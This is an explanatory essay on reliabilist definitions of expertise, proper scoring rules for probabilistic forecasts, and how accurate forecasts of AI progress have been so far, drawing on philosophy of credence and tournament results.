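# Reliabilist definitions of expertise and whether forecasters of AI can be shown to be reliable

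## What does it mean to define an expert by true belief?

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Reliabilists hold that whether a belief is justified depends on whether the process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs. On a related definition of expertise, an expert on a subject is someone who holds many true beliefs about it and few false ones. Philosophers call definitions based on truth in this way veritistic. They are easy to apply to a weather forecaster, whose predictions anyone can check the next day, but much harder to apply to people who forecast the future of artificial intelligence, because many of their claims concern events that are decades away or that nobody would survive to confirm.

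Governments still have to decide whom to listen to. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes policy leaders who often defer to a community of computer scientists, technology leaders and think-tank researchers, and whose chosen advisers are deeply divided about where AI is heading. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a prominent AI researcher, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks it is effectively zero. Such estimates are credences, or degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Both men are regarded as experts, but at least one of them is far from the truth.

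### Reliable processes

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman (1979) wanted to explain why people count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified, without using terms such as "warranted" or "good grounds", which already assume an answer. He rejected earlier proposals by giving cases where a belief meets the proposed condition but was formed in a bad way. In one case, Nelson believes a complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. The belief could not have been false, but Nelson is not justified in holding it. Goldman concluded that a theory of justification has to take into account what causes a belief.

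Goldman then compared the causes of beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation lead to error much of the time, while perception, memory and good reasoning generally lead to truth. He concluded that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones, a view called process reliabilism. Justification comes in degrees, as reliability does. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better-justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, because distant glimpses are wrong more often. Goldman didn't specify exactly how reliable a process must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the required share of true beliefs below 1.0 and presumably well above 0.5.

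He also left it unclear whether a "tendency" is the actual long-run frequency of truths or the frequency across realistic situations that may never occur. The distinction hardly matters for eyesight, but it matters a good deal for a method of forecasting a one-time transition, because there is no long run of actual cases to count.

Goldman had to amend his account for reasoning, because even a flawless argument can end in a falsehood if it starts from one. He requires only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that when the starting beliefs are true, a sufficient share of the conclusions are true as well. A belief reached by reasoning is then justified if the reasoning is conditionally reliable and the starting beliefs were justified. Most forecasts of AI are reached by reasoning. Someone who extrapolates the growth of computing power, for example, needs a sound way of extrapolating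 and justified beliefs about how computing power has grown so far.

The theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. A person may have forgotten the evidence for a belief and still hold it justifiably. Critics thought this made justification too easy. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. One day this power leads Norman to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified, even though the process that produced it is reliable. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Goldman's later work, is that people carry mental lists of good and bad processes, based on the track records they have observed. On this account, Norman's belief seems unjustified because clairvoyance resembles something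 on the bad list. If that is right, the verdict on Norman reflects what other people have been able to check. Someone who forecasts AI using a sound method that nobody has tested is in much the same position.

### From justified beliefs to experts

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) defines an expert in a subject as someone with an extensive fund of true beliefs about it and the skills or methods to apply that fund successfully to new questions. High credences in true propositions also count. The expert must do better than most people and reach some minimum level. In forecasting, the skill matters most, because someone who knows everything about chip design and the history of neural networks may still get the next question wrong.

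Goldman also separates the primary questions of a field, the ones its researchers chiefly want answered, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and prominent people's views of it. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both, while an expert in the weak sense need only have mastered the secondary questions. Two people who have read every paper on when machines will match human abilities are both experts in the weak sense, but if they give opposite answers, at most one can be largely right about the primary questions. A government that wants to know what will happen needs expertise in the strong sense, but much of what passes for expertise on the future of AI may be of the weak sort.

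Although people in practice go by reputation, there is reason to define expertise by truth, partly because laypeople consult experts in the hope of learning a true answer. Reputation also presupposes an objective sense of expertise. For Goldman, an expert by reputation is someone whom many people believe to be an expert in the objective sense, so the objective sense has to come first. Anna-Maria Asunta Eder and Peter Brössel, in an entry also titled *Experts*, argue that if a reputation for expertise were enough to make someone an expert, calling a celebrated quack a fake would be a contradiction.

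Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik have argued that, on matters affecting the public, nobody has expert authority without the public's trust, partly because there is no impartial position from which to assess whether an expert's claims are true. In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) asks how many laypeople would have to trust an expert, and what would follow if large numbers trusted creationists and Darwinists equally. His counterexample is Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth, who was right although nobody believed her. The counterexample seems correct, and it suits forecasters especially well. The worry about impartiality has some force for AI, but it concerns who can tell whether a forecast is true, and gives no reason to think that popularity could make it true.

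### Evidence in place of truth

A more serious rival definition keeps expertise objective and measures it by evidence. Goldman himself set out two versions in 2018. In the simpler version, an expert has substantially more or better evidence about the subject than most people in the comparison class. An observer can often apply this test before any outcome is known, by looking at what someone has read, measured or built. But someone can have good evidence and ignore it, so Goldman's fuller version adds that an expert regularly fits their credences to the total evidence.

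Definitions based on fit with the evidence exclude the lucky guesser, who arrives at true beliefs by chance and would count as an expert if we only counted true beliefs. But if people disagree about what a body of evidence supports, the same credence can fit it by one standard and not by another. Goldman thought that reasonable standards overlap enough to leave plenty of clear cases, but forecasting AI is probably not one of them. Forecasters share much of the public evidence, and a good part of their disagreement is over how much they can infer about the world in 2050 from, say, a rising trend in test scores.

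The guesser is also less of a problem for the 2001 definition than for a bare count of true beliefs, because that definition requires success on new questions, and a guesser is unlikely to keep getting them right. Goldman observes that many expert questions have countless possible answers, so nobody lands a spacecraft on the Moon by guessing the right series of steps. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess. A coin toss has an even chance of being right about whether some kind of AI will exist by 2035.

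Thomas Grundmann's *Experts* presents a more serious problem for defining experts by true belief. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician, immediately answers any question Max asks him. Max can therefore form true mathematical beliefs on demand, even on new questions, yet he is plainly not a mathematician. Someone who copies a very good forecasting group's published numbers is in the same position. In *What Do Experts Know?*, Iskra Fileva similarly denies that a layperson becomes an expert by learning many truths about cosmology from books. She thinks an expert needs deeper understanding and must be able to form justified beliefs without relying entirely on another expert's word.

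How much this matters depends on what people need from the expert. Someone who only wants the answer does as well asking Max as asking Andrew, as long as Max can reach Andrew by phone.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding belongs in the definition. Grundmann thinks it does not, and cites the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who grasped correct results without having proofs. Eder and Brössel reply that Ramanujan's gift looks like a prime example of understanding. A forecaster who is often right but cannot explain why would raise the same question. Eder and Brössel also report that no definition of "expert" is widely accepted, and decline to offer one.

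Grundmann's own proposal has three conditions. An expert has more evidence than the majority, reasons from it with greater conditional reliability than they do, and is on that basis sufficiently competent, meaning able to form many beliefs about the subject reliably. The third condition excludes people like Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, who was never an expert however many skulls he examined, because the shape of a skull does not reveal personality. So even the best evidence-based definition requires forecasters to be right often enough, and it also restricts how they can reach their beliefs.

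### Being an expert and identifying one

A layperson can't tell from any of these definitions whom to trust. They define what an expert is, and how to recognise one is a separate question, which Goldman later addressed in *How Can You Spot the Experts?* (2021). Confusing the two questions leads to mistakes, because a forecaster may be an expert even if nobody can tell, and someone to whom everyone defers may know nothing.

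Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Several of these are weak for questions about the future of AI.

- **Arguments.** Laypeople can seldom judge technical premises, and a polished debater may simply be a polished debater.
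- **Agreement.** The AI experts disagree. Even where many of them line up, their number adds weight only if they are at least partly independent. A guru's devoted followers add nothing to the guru's own word.
- **Credentials.** Fileva thinks institutional marks such as advanced training and professional recognition are a layperson's best bet. But a doctorate in machine learning certifies knowledge of machine learning, and the social effects of AI in 2050 are another subject.
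- **Interests.** Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies sponsored. Technology leaders who forecast AI often have money at stake too. Knowing this tells a listener whom to discount, and leaves open whom to believe.

That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the layperson's best evidence. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Only a specialist can assess it today, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day by looking at the sky. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some way of knowing that others lack, and a layperson can establish this without learning any astronomy.

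### When claims about AI resolve

A forecast can be checked against the outcome only if its question resolves, meaning that events settle the answer under rules stated in advance. Claims about AI differ greatly in whether and when they resolve.

Some questions about AI resolve within a year or two, such as whether any model will score above 90% on a particular benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) by the end of next year. Forecasting tournaments have also mostly asked short-range questions, usually about politics and economics. People selected for top accuracy in these tournaments are called superforecasters.

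Other claims will take decades to check. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites an older survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061. Even if the tasks and the standard of performance are fixed beforehand, checking that date from 2026 means waiting 35 years.

A third group, which includes "Artificial general intelligence exists", can be resolved only by a judgement that people will dispute. *Making AI Inevitable* uses the term loosely, for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of different tasks. Two people who agree on every fact about what AI systems can do could still disagree for years about whether such AI already exists, if one takes "a range" to mean a few dozen tasks and the other takes it to mean nearly everything people do.

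In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, issued a widely publicised statement warning of the risk of human extinction from AI. If AI did kill everyone, the forecasters who had predicted it would be right, but nobody would be left to score them. People can score a forecast of extinction only if it sets a deadline and they outlive it. Every such forecast they score will therefore have failed, however high the risk really was.

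A truth-based account of expertise is hard to apply to AI forecasters, because governments consult them mainly about long-run change, general intelligence and catastrophe, while the forecasts that anyone can check so far are mostly about nearer and smaller things. There may already be experts on the future of AI, in Goldman's sense, whom nobody can identify. There may also be none, since people usually need feedback to become good at something. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* (2024), a study of the psychology of expertise, locates true experts in regular environments whose patterns they have had a long time to learn. Nobody has had that chance with the arrival of general intelligence or with extinction. Anyone who argues for trusting an AI forecaster on such matters therefore has to show that skill at questions that have been resolved carries over to questions that have not,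 or find some other sign of reliability.

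## What is reliability when forecasts are probabilities?

Showing that a forecaster's skill carries over from one set of questions to another requires a way to measure that skill. Goldman defines an expert by weighing a person's true beliefs against their false ones. This works well enough for yes-or-no answers, but forecasters of AI mostly give probabilities. Someone who gives an AI system a 30% chance of passing some test by the end of next year thinks it probably won't pass, but has not said that it won't.

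Tang points out in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* that a credence of 0.5 that the streets are wet is neither true nor false, so there is no ratio of true credences to false ones. Counting how often the things a person thinks likelier than not turn out to be true would give a ratio, but it wouldn't show whether the credences were too high or too low. Tang gives the example of someone who knows that it rains in a city on 90% of days, but still gives rain a 51% chance every day for a month. If it happens to rain every day that month, all of the forecasts count as right, even though 51% was far too low.

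### Three forecasters

Suppose that forecasters A, B and C give probabilities for the same 100 events, 50 of which happen. A gives every event a 50% chance. B gives 50 of the events an 80% chance, and 40 of them happen, and gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 10 of them happen. C divides the events as B does, but gives 100% to the first group and 0% to the second.

B and C were each on the right side of 50% for 80 questions, so they have the same truth ratio, even though C was certain of the wrong answer on 20 questions. A never took a side, so A has no truth ratio.

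Calibration does separate B from C. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. B is perfectly calibrated, while C is right only 80% of the time when certain. But A is also perfectly calibrated, so calibration cannot separate A from B, even though B knows a good deal about which events will happen and A's answers contain no information about that.

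In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that distinguishes all three. The Brier score is the average, over all the questions, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A's gap is always 0.5, so A scores 0.25. B's gap is 0.2 on 80 questions and 0.8 on the other 20, so B scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. C has no gap on 80 questions and a gap of 1 on the other 20, so C scores 0.20.

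The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, averaged in the same way. With natural logarithms, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.50. C gave zero probability to 20 things that happened, and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so C comes last. If C had said 99% and 1% instead, C's logarithmic score would be 0.93, still worse than A's, but C's Brier score would be about 0.196, still better than A's.

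The two scores differ most over extreme probabilities, which matters for AI because some prominent estimates of the chance of catastrophe are close to 0 or 1. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, credits the meteorologists Sanders and Murphy with showing how to split the Brier score into parts. In Murphy's version, the score equals calibration error minus discrimination plus a base-rate term. To calculate the first two, one groups the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size. Discrimination is the squared gap between that share and the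 share of all events that happened (the base rate), averaged in the same way. The base-rate term is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

| Forecaster | On the right side of 50% | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate term | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 50%) | never takes a side | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
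| B (80% and 20%) | 80% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| C (100% and 0%) | 80% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 | infinite |

C sorted the questions in the same way as B, so C discriminates equally well but loses 0.04 through overconfidence. A loses nothing through overconfidence but does not discriminate at all.

Without squaring, the average gap is 0.50 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.20 for C, so C would come first. Goldman once proposed measuring credences this way, but Dunn objects that the unsquared score encourages exaggeration. Someone who thinks an event 70% likely expects an average gap of 0.42 from saying 70%, but only 0.30 from saying 100%. With the Brier score, the same person expects 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%, and does best by giving their real opinion. Scores with this property are called strictly proper. The logarithmic score is another example. According to the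 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, strictly proper scores are the measures that philosophers working on accuracy now most commonly assume.

### Calibrated habits and processes

Philosophers have mostly asked what makes a credence reliable or justified, which is a narrower question than who is an expert. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, gave an answer based on calibration. He imagined a man with a fixed habit of thought about whether yellow toadstools are unwholesome. Ramsey said the man's confidence that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome should equal the proportion that in fact are. People can then praise or blame a habit according to how close its credences are to the actual frequency of truth, and a single opinion according to the habit behind it.

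Tang (2025) stresses in *Ramsey's Reliabilism* that Ramsey required a person's credence to match the actual frequency, whether or not the person knows what that frequency is. Ramsey wanted this match because he thought that the purpose of belief is to guide action. On Tang's reconstruction, people whose credences differ from the frequencies will keep choosing whatever looks best to them and will do worse in the long run than they expected.

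Dunn turns Ramsey's idea into a measure of reliability: the smaller the calibration error of the credences a process produces, the more reliable the process. The measure also counts credences the process would have produced in nearby situations, because a process can have a good actual record by luck. In one of Dunn's cases, a professor lies to every other student who asks him a question. Jane has always happened to ask when he was due to tell the truth, so everything she has learned from him is true, but her way of learning it is unreliable. A track record is therefore only evidence that a forecaster is reliable.

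Dunn's main reason for not using the average Brier score as the measure of reliability is that poor use of good evidence can score better than good use of weaker evidence. Suppose that whenever a birdwatcher sees a blue patch in a tree, she becomes 95% confident that it is a blue jay, and she is right 95% of the time. When she sees a red patch, she becomes 70% confident that it is a cardinal, and she is right 70% of the time, since some red patches are berries. Her average Brier scores are 0.0475 for blue jays and 0.21 for cardinals, where lower is better. A second birdwatcher is only 60% confident of a blue jay when she sees a blue patch, even though one is there 95% of the time. She makes poor use of her evidence, but her score of 0.17 is still better than the first birdwatcher's score for cardinals.

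Dunn thinks this is the wrong verdict, because 70% is the best possible response to a red patch and 60% is a bad response to a blue one. Other scores that reward closeness to the truth have the same problem, since a credence of 70% can never be as close to the truth as one of 95%. Splitting the scores shows why. Calibration error accounts for 0.1225 of the second birdwatcher's 0.17, but for none of the 0.21 for cardinals, which is entirely due to the berries.

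Goldman rejected calibration as a measure of reliability in 1986 because someone can be perfectly calibrated by giving every proposition the same probability. If 70% of the propositions on which they have an opinion are true, they need only give each one 70%. Dunn replies that such a match would usually be an accident and would disappear in slightly different situations. It is not an accident, however, if someone has an opinion on the negation of every proposition they consider and gives everything 50%. Exactly half of those propositions must be true, so the person will be calibrated whatever happens. Dunn accepts that this person is perfectly reliable, and compares them to someone who sees a tiger running towards them and concludes only that either there is a tiger or there isn't, which is a poor response but not an unreliable one.

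Dunn applies the same view to a medical case. Of 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 have a broken one. A doctor who goes by the swelling alone gives each patient a 70% chance of a break. A doctor who also asks about pain gives a 90% chance to the 50 patients in severe pain, 45 of whom have a break, and a 50% chance to the other 50, 25 of whom have one. Both methods are perfectly calibrated. Dunn accepts that the second is better, but attributes its advantage to discriminating power, which Dunn treats as a different virtue from reliability. On this view, A and B are equally reliable, and B is better in another way. That is a defensible use of the word "reliable", but it means that expertise requires more than reliability.

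### Credences and their grounds

Tang doubts that calibration is enough to justify even a single credence. Suppose a weather forecaster knows that it rains on 20% of days in a city and says 20% every morning without looking at the latest data. She is calibrated, but if she has been given strong evidence that it will rain today, her 20% credence for today is not justified.

Tang's own account sets two conditions for a justified credence of x in a proposition. The credence must rest on a ground, such as an experience or someone's testimony, that gives the proposition a probability of about x. The person must also lack a more inclusive ground, meaning a fuller body of evidence, that makes the proposition noticeably more or less likely than x. Under the second condition, someone who seems to see an elephant is not justified in being confident that one is there if they are ignoring a memory of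 taking a drug that causes elephant hallucinations.

Tang uses "likely" to mean a frequency across similar cases, including hypothetical ones, so the account can cover events that happen only once. In Tang's example, a biology teacher tells Ida that Darwin was born in 1809, and Ida gives this a credence of 0.9. Darwin's birth can't be repeated, but Ida also believes other things the teacher says about Darwin, and her credence may well be justified if about 90% of those are true. A credence about the first AI to match human abilities might be justified in the same way, by how often similar reasoning has led to the truth about other things, though people will disagree about which reasoning is similar.

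On this account, A's forecasts break the second condition if A has seen the evidence that B used to divide the questions. If A hasn't seen it, every one of them is justified, because half of the events happen and A has nothing better to go on. So A's forecasts can be unjustified because A ignored evidence, but not because A lacked it. That seems fair as a judgement of A's rationality, but it would be a strange way to choose an adviser.

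### The Connection Problem

Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, objects that neither Dunn's account nor Tang's explains why people should value justified credences more than unjustified ones, as they do. A credence could match many other quantities, such as the proportion of people with the same evidence who have formed an opinion on the matter, and nobody would think it better for that. Dunn and Tang therefore need to explain why matching a frequency of truths is better, which Pettigrew calls the Connection Problem. He doesn't think calibration is valuable in itself, partly because it is easy to achieve by giving 50% to everything. If it were, someone who gives 99% to a truth and 1% to its negation would count as worse off than someone who gives 50% to each, because only the second person is calibrated on that pair.

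For Pettigrew, a credence is more valuable the closer it is to the truth. He considers it justified if, given the ground on which it rests, no other credence in the same proposition has noticeably higher expected accuracy. The expectation uses the objective probability, regardless of what the believer thinks.

He then proves that a credence satisfies this account if and only if it satisfies the other two. He first defines a process narrowly, as forming a credence of x in a particular proposition on a particular ground. Such a process produces only one credence, so it is calibrated if x matches the share of nearby cases with that ground in which the proposition is true. That share is more or less what Tang means by an objective probability, so Dunn's condition and Tang's are equivalent.

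The second step uses strictly proper scores. Suppose the ground gives the proposition a probability of p. With the Brier score, the expected penalty for a credence of x is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which simplifies to (x − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on x, and the first is smallest when x equals p. Every strictly proper score has its best expected value when x equals p. If the score also varies continuously with the credence, credences close to p do almost as well.

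Pettigrew has to adjust Tang's account to get this result, because of a puzzle about a die. Two people know that a fair die has landed on 2 or 3, but one of them learned this in two pieces, first that the number is less than 4 and then that it is greater than 1. Both give 50% to an even number because the die is fair. Given only that the number is less than 4, the chance of an even number is one in three, so under Tang's second condition the credence of the person who learned it in pieces is unjustified and the other person's is justified. There seems to be no good reason to treat them differently. Pettigrew therefore distinguishes two senses of "justified", one that depends only on the ground on which a credence rests and another that depends on the person's most inclusive ground.

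His proof shows why calibration matters, since a calibrated credence is the most accurate one that a given ground allows. But the proof compares credences that rest on the same ground, and A and B have different grounds. Both do as well as their grounds allow, and B scores better because B's grounds are better. The difference in their scores comes entirely from p(1 − p). A theory of justified credence can ignore that difference, but a theory of expertise can't, because people consult experts largely to benefit from better grounds than their own.

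### Bayesian rules

Bayesianism, the leading formal theory of rational credence, has two main rules. A person's credences at any one time must obey the laws of probability, and a person who learns something new must conditionalize, which means adopting the credences they previously held conditional on learning it. Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (2026), objects that the accounts of Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew all allow people to break these rules and still have fully justified credences.

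Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, based on a trend in computing power, and a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, based on a survey. Each number might match how often forecasts with that kind of basis come true. But holding both is incoherent, because anything that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2040. The objection is weaker if we require all of a person's credences to match the probabilities given their whole evidence, since those probabilities are themselves coherent.

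Beddor repairs the theory by going back to closeness to the truth. He defines the reliability of a credence as its average accuracy across situations relevantly similar to the person's own, and measures accuracy as one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. If it is raining in half of the similar situations, a credence of 0.9 in rain has an average accuracy of 0.59, a credence of 0.2 has 0.66, and a credence of 0.5 has the highest, 0.75. In general, the most reliable credence equals the share of similar situations in which the proposition is true. These shares satisfy the laws of probability, so a set of credences that violates those laws is never as reliable as it could be.

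The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) has an example of how someone loses accuracy when their probabilities don't add up to 100%. The person gives a coin a 70% chance of landing heads and a 60% chance of landing tails. Credences of 55% and 45% would have a better total Brier score whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Beddor applies his test first to a person's priors, which are their credences before seeing any evidence, and then to how they update them. Suppose again that it is raining in half of the similar situations, and that looking out of the window gives the right answer 90% of the time. Someone who moves from 50% to 90% on seeing rain will be more accurate, on average, than someone who stays at 50% whatever they see. Beddor shows that conditionalizing is the most reliable way to update if the person's priors are already as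 reliable as possible, what they learn is true, and they can tell what they have learned. He compares it only with methods that give the same response whenever the person learns the same thing, which excludes simply knowing all the answers.

The condition on priors is demanding. Someone whose priors make them expect fewer green emeralds the more they see will do worse by conditionalizing on those priors than by borrowing someone else's. A person who begins certain that the moon is made of green cheese can obey both Bayesian rules for life. Two forecasters who read the same papers on AI and update correctly may still end up far apart because they started far apart, and we can't tell from the rules which of them is closer to the truth. Conversely, a single credence can be highly reliable even if it belongs to an incoherent set, so an incoherent forecaster may still be worth listening to on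 a particular question.

Beddor can answer Dunn's objection about the birds even though he measures reliability by accuracy. He suggests that a credence is reliable enough if it is as accurate as the person could have managed on that topic. A credence of 70% in a cardinal passes this test and one of 60% in a blue jay fails. Tang had earlier considered a similar proposal and found it hard to say what a person could have managed. If that includes anything physically possible, almost everyone fails, but if it includes only what the person is able to do, someone who can't follow a simple argument passes easily. Beddor accepts that limited people can have justified credences as long as they do their best. That is reasonable for justification but not for expertise, because a forecaster can do their best and still forecast badly.

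### A standard for expert forecasters

The best argument for calibration is Ramsey's, that people act on probabilities. Suppose that each event in the example of A, B and C causes a loss of 100 unless a government has paid 10 for a precaution, and that the government pays whenever the expected loss is greater than the price. A government that listens to A or B will pay every time, at a total cost of 1,000. One that listens to C will buy only 50 precautions and suffer 10 losses that C had ruled out, at a total cost of 1,500. C's overconfidence makes C a worse adviser than A, who has no idea which events will happen.

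If a precaution costs 30, the result changes. The government that listens to A still buys one every time, for a total cost of 3,000. One that listens to B or C buys 50 precautions and suffers 10 losses, for a total cost of 2,500. A's perfect calibration doesn't help here, because the government needs to know which events to prepare for.

Experts were defined by truth because people consult them in the hope of learning true answers. That is a reason to measure reliability by accuracy rather than calibration, since calibration can reward credences that are far from the truth. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coin lands heads on the first of 1,000 tosses and tails on all the rest. A credence of 0.001 in heads on the first toss is then perfectly calibrated, while a credence of 0.993 is not, although it is much closer to the truth. Defenders of calibration can reply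 that credences aim to match frequencies rather than the truth. Someone giving a theory of justified credence may be able to say that, but it is inconsistent with defining experts by truth.

Accuracy therefore seems the better standard for an expert, and Dunn's bird example is less of a problem here than it was for reliability. Goldman's expert has to do better than most people. When people answer the same questions, the base-rate term is the same for all of them, so any difference between their Brier scores comes from calibration and discrimination. Dunn's objection depends on comparing scores for blue jays with scores for cardinals, and comparisons between different sets of questions need some correction for difficulty.

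By this standard, an expert forecaster is someone whose probabilities tend to be more accurate than most people's on the same questions, as measured by a strictly proper score. "Tend" has to cover similar questions that nobody asked, for the reason Dunn gives with Jane and the professor. Evaluators should also choose the score in advance, because C beats A on the Brier score but loses to A on the logarithmic score.

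Calibration affects any such score, but how much poor calibration matters to a listener depends on whether they know the forecaster's record. Someone who has seen C's record can read C's 100% as 80% and C's 0% as 20%, and will then have B's forecasts. No such correction would turn A's forecasts into B's, so when the record is long, poor discrimination is a more serious fault than poor calibration. Without a record, a listener has no way to correct for overconfidence. If a forecaster gives a 99% chance of catastrophe and none of their forecasts on such matters has resolved, nobody can say whether to read it as 99%, 80% or 10%.

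## How accurate have forecasts of AI been so far?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophe or general intelligence, but many people have forecast nearer developments in AI, and researchers have scored some of those forecasts. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, including superforecasters, who had earned their title by being accurate about other subjects. The leaders of AI companies have tended to expect faster progress than occurred.

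### Early predictions

People have predicted the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s, usually by naming a year. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 such predictions. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and the latest predictions closely resembled older ones that had already failed. These predictions don't include probabilities, so nobody can give them a Brier score. But if people in the 1960s and people in the 2000s both predicted human-level AI in 20 years, at least one group was wrong by decades.

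Surveys of AI researchers asked for probabilities and included nearer milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports one of these surveys, cites a long-term study of political forecasting, in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, as a reason to doubt the respondents. It also gives reasons for optimism about such forecasts. Individual breakthroughs are hard to foresee, but progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been regular over long periods, and combining many people's forecasts usually beats picking one person's at random. The respondents also expected AI to reach many milestones within ten years, so those forecasts could soon be checked.

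In early tests, forecasters underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a survey from mid-2022 in which machine learning experts expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay, or answer easily googled questions better than an expert. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. A year before that survey, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted scores on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects). Their predictions were far too low. Forecasters in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023 also underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it by even more.

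### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough test so far began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts in one of those subjects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first forecast alone, then debated online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for more distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

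By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a reading-comprehension benchmark, and the olympiad is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

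| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four of these errors were in the same direction, though nobody can put a high probability on everything that happens. The largest was on the olympiad question, where superforecasters gave the outcome about a 1 in 43 chance. If we treat each group's figure as a single forecast, the Brier penalties for that question are similar, at 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for domain experts, but the logarithmic penalties are much further apart, at 3.8 and 2.5.

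The domain experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts. The domain experts may therefore have forecast AI more accurately because specialists tend to expect fast technical progress, rather than because they understood AI better.

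Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the middle of a field and its bottom 3%.

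So both groups knew more than the public. But individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no expertise, which are to predict that nothing will change and to predict that the current trend will continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. AI benchmarks don't fit either description, and in 2022 a no-change rule would have predicted that AI would never win an olympiad gold. The rule's good overall score is therefore no reason to use it for AI.

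Combining forecasts helped a lot. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend. Taking a median cancels errors in opposite directions, so it can't have helped much with forecasts of AI progress, which most participants underestimated.

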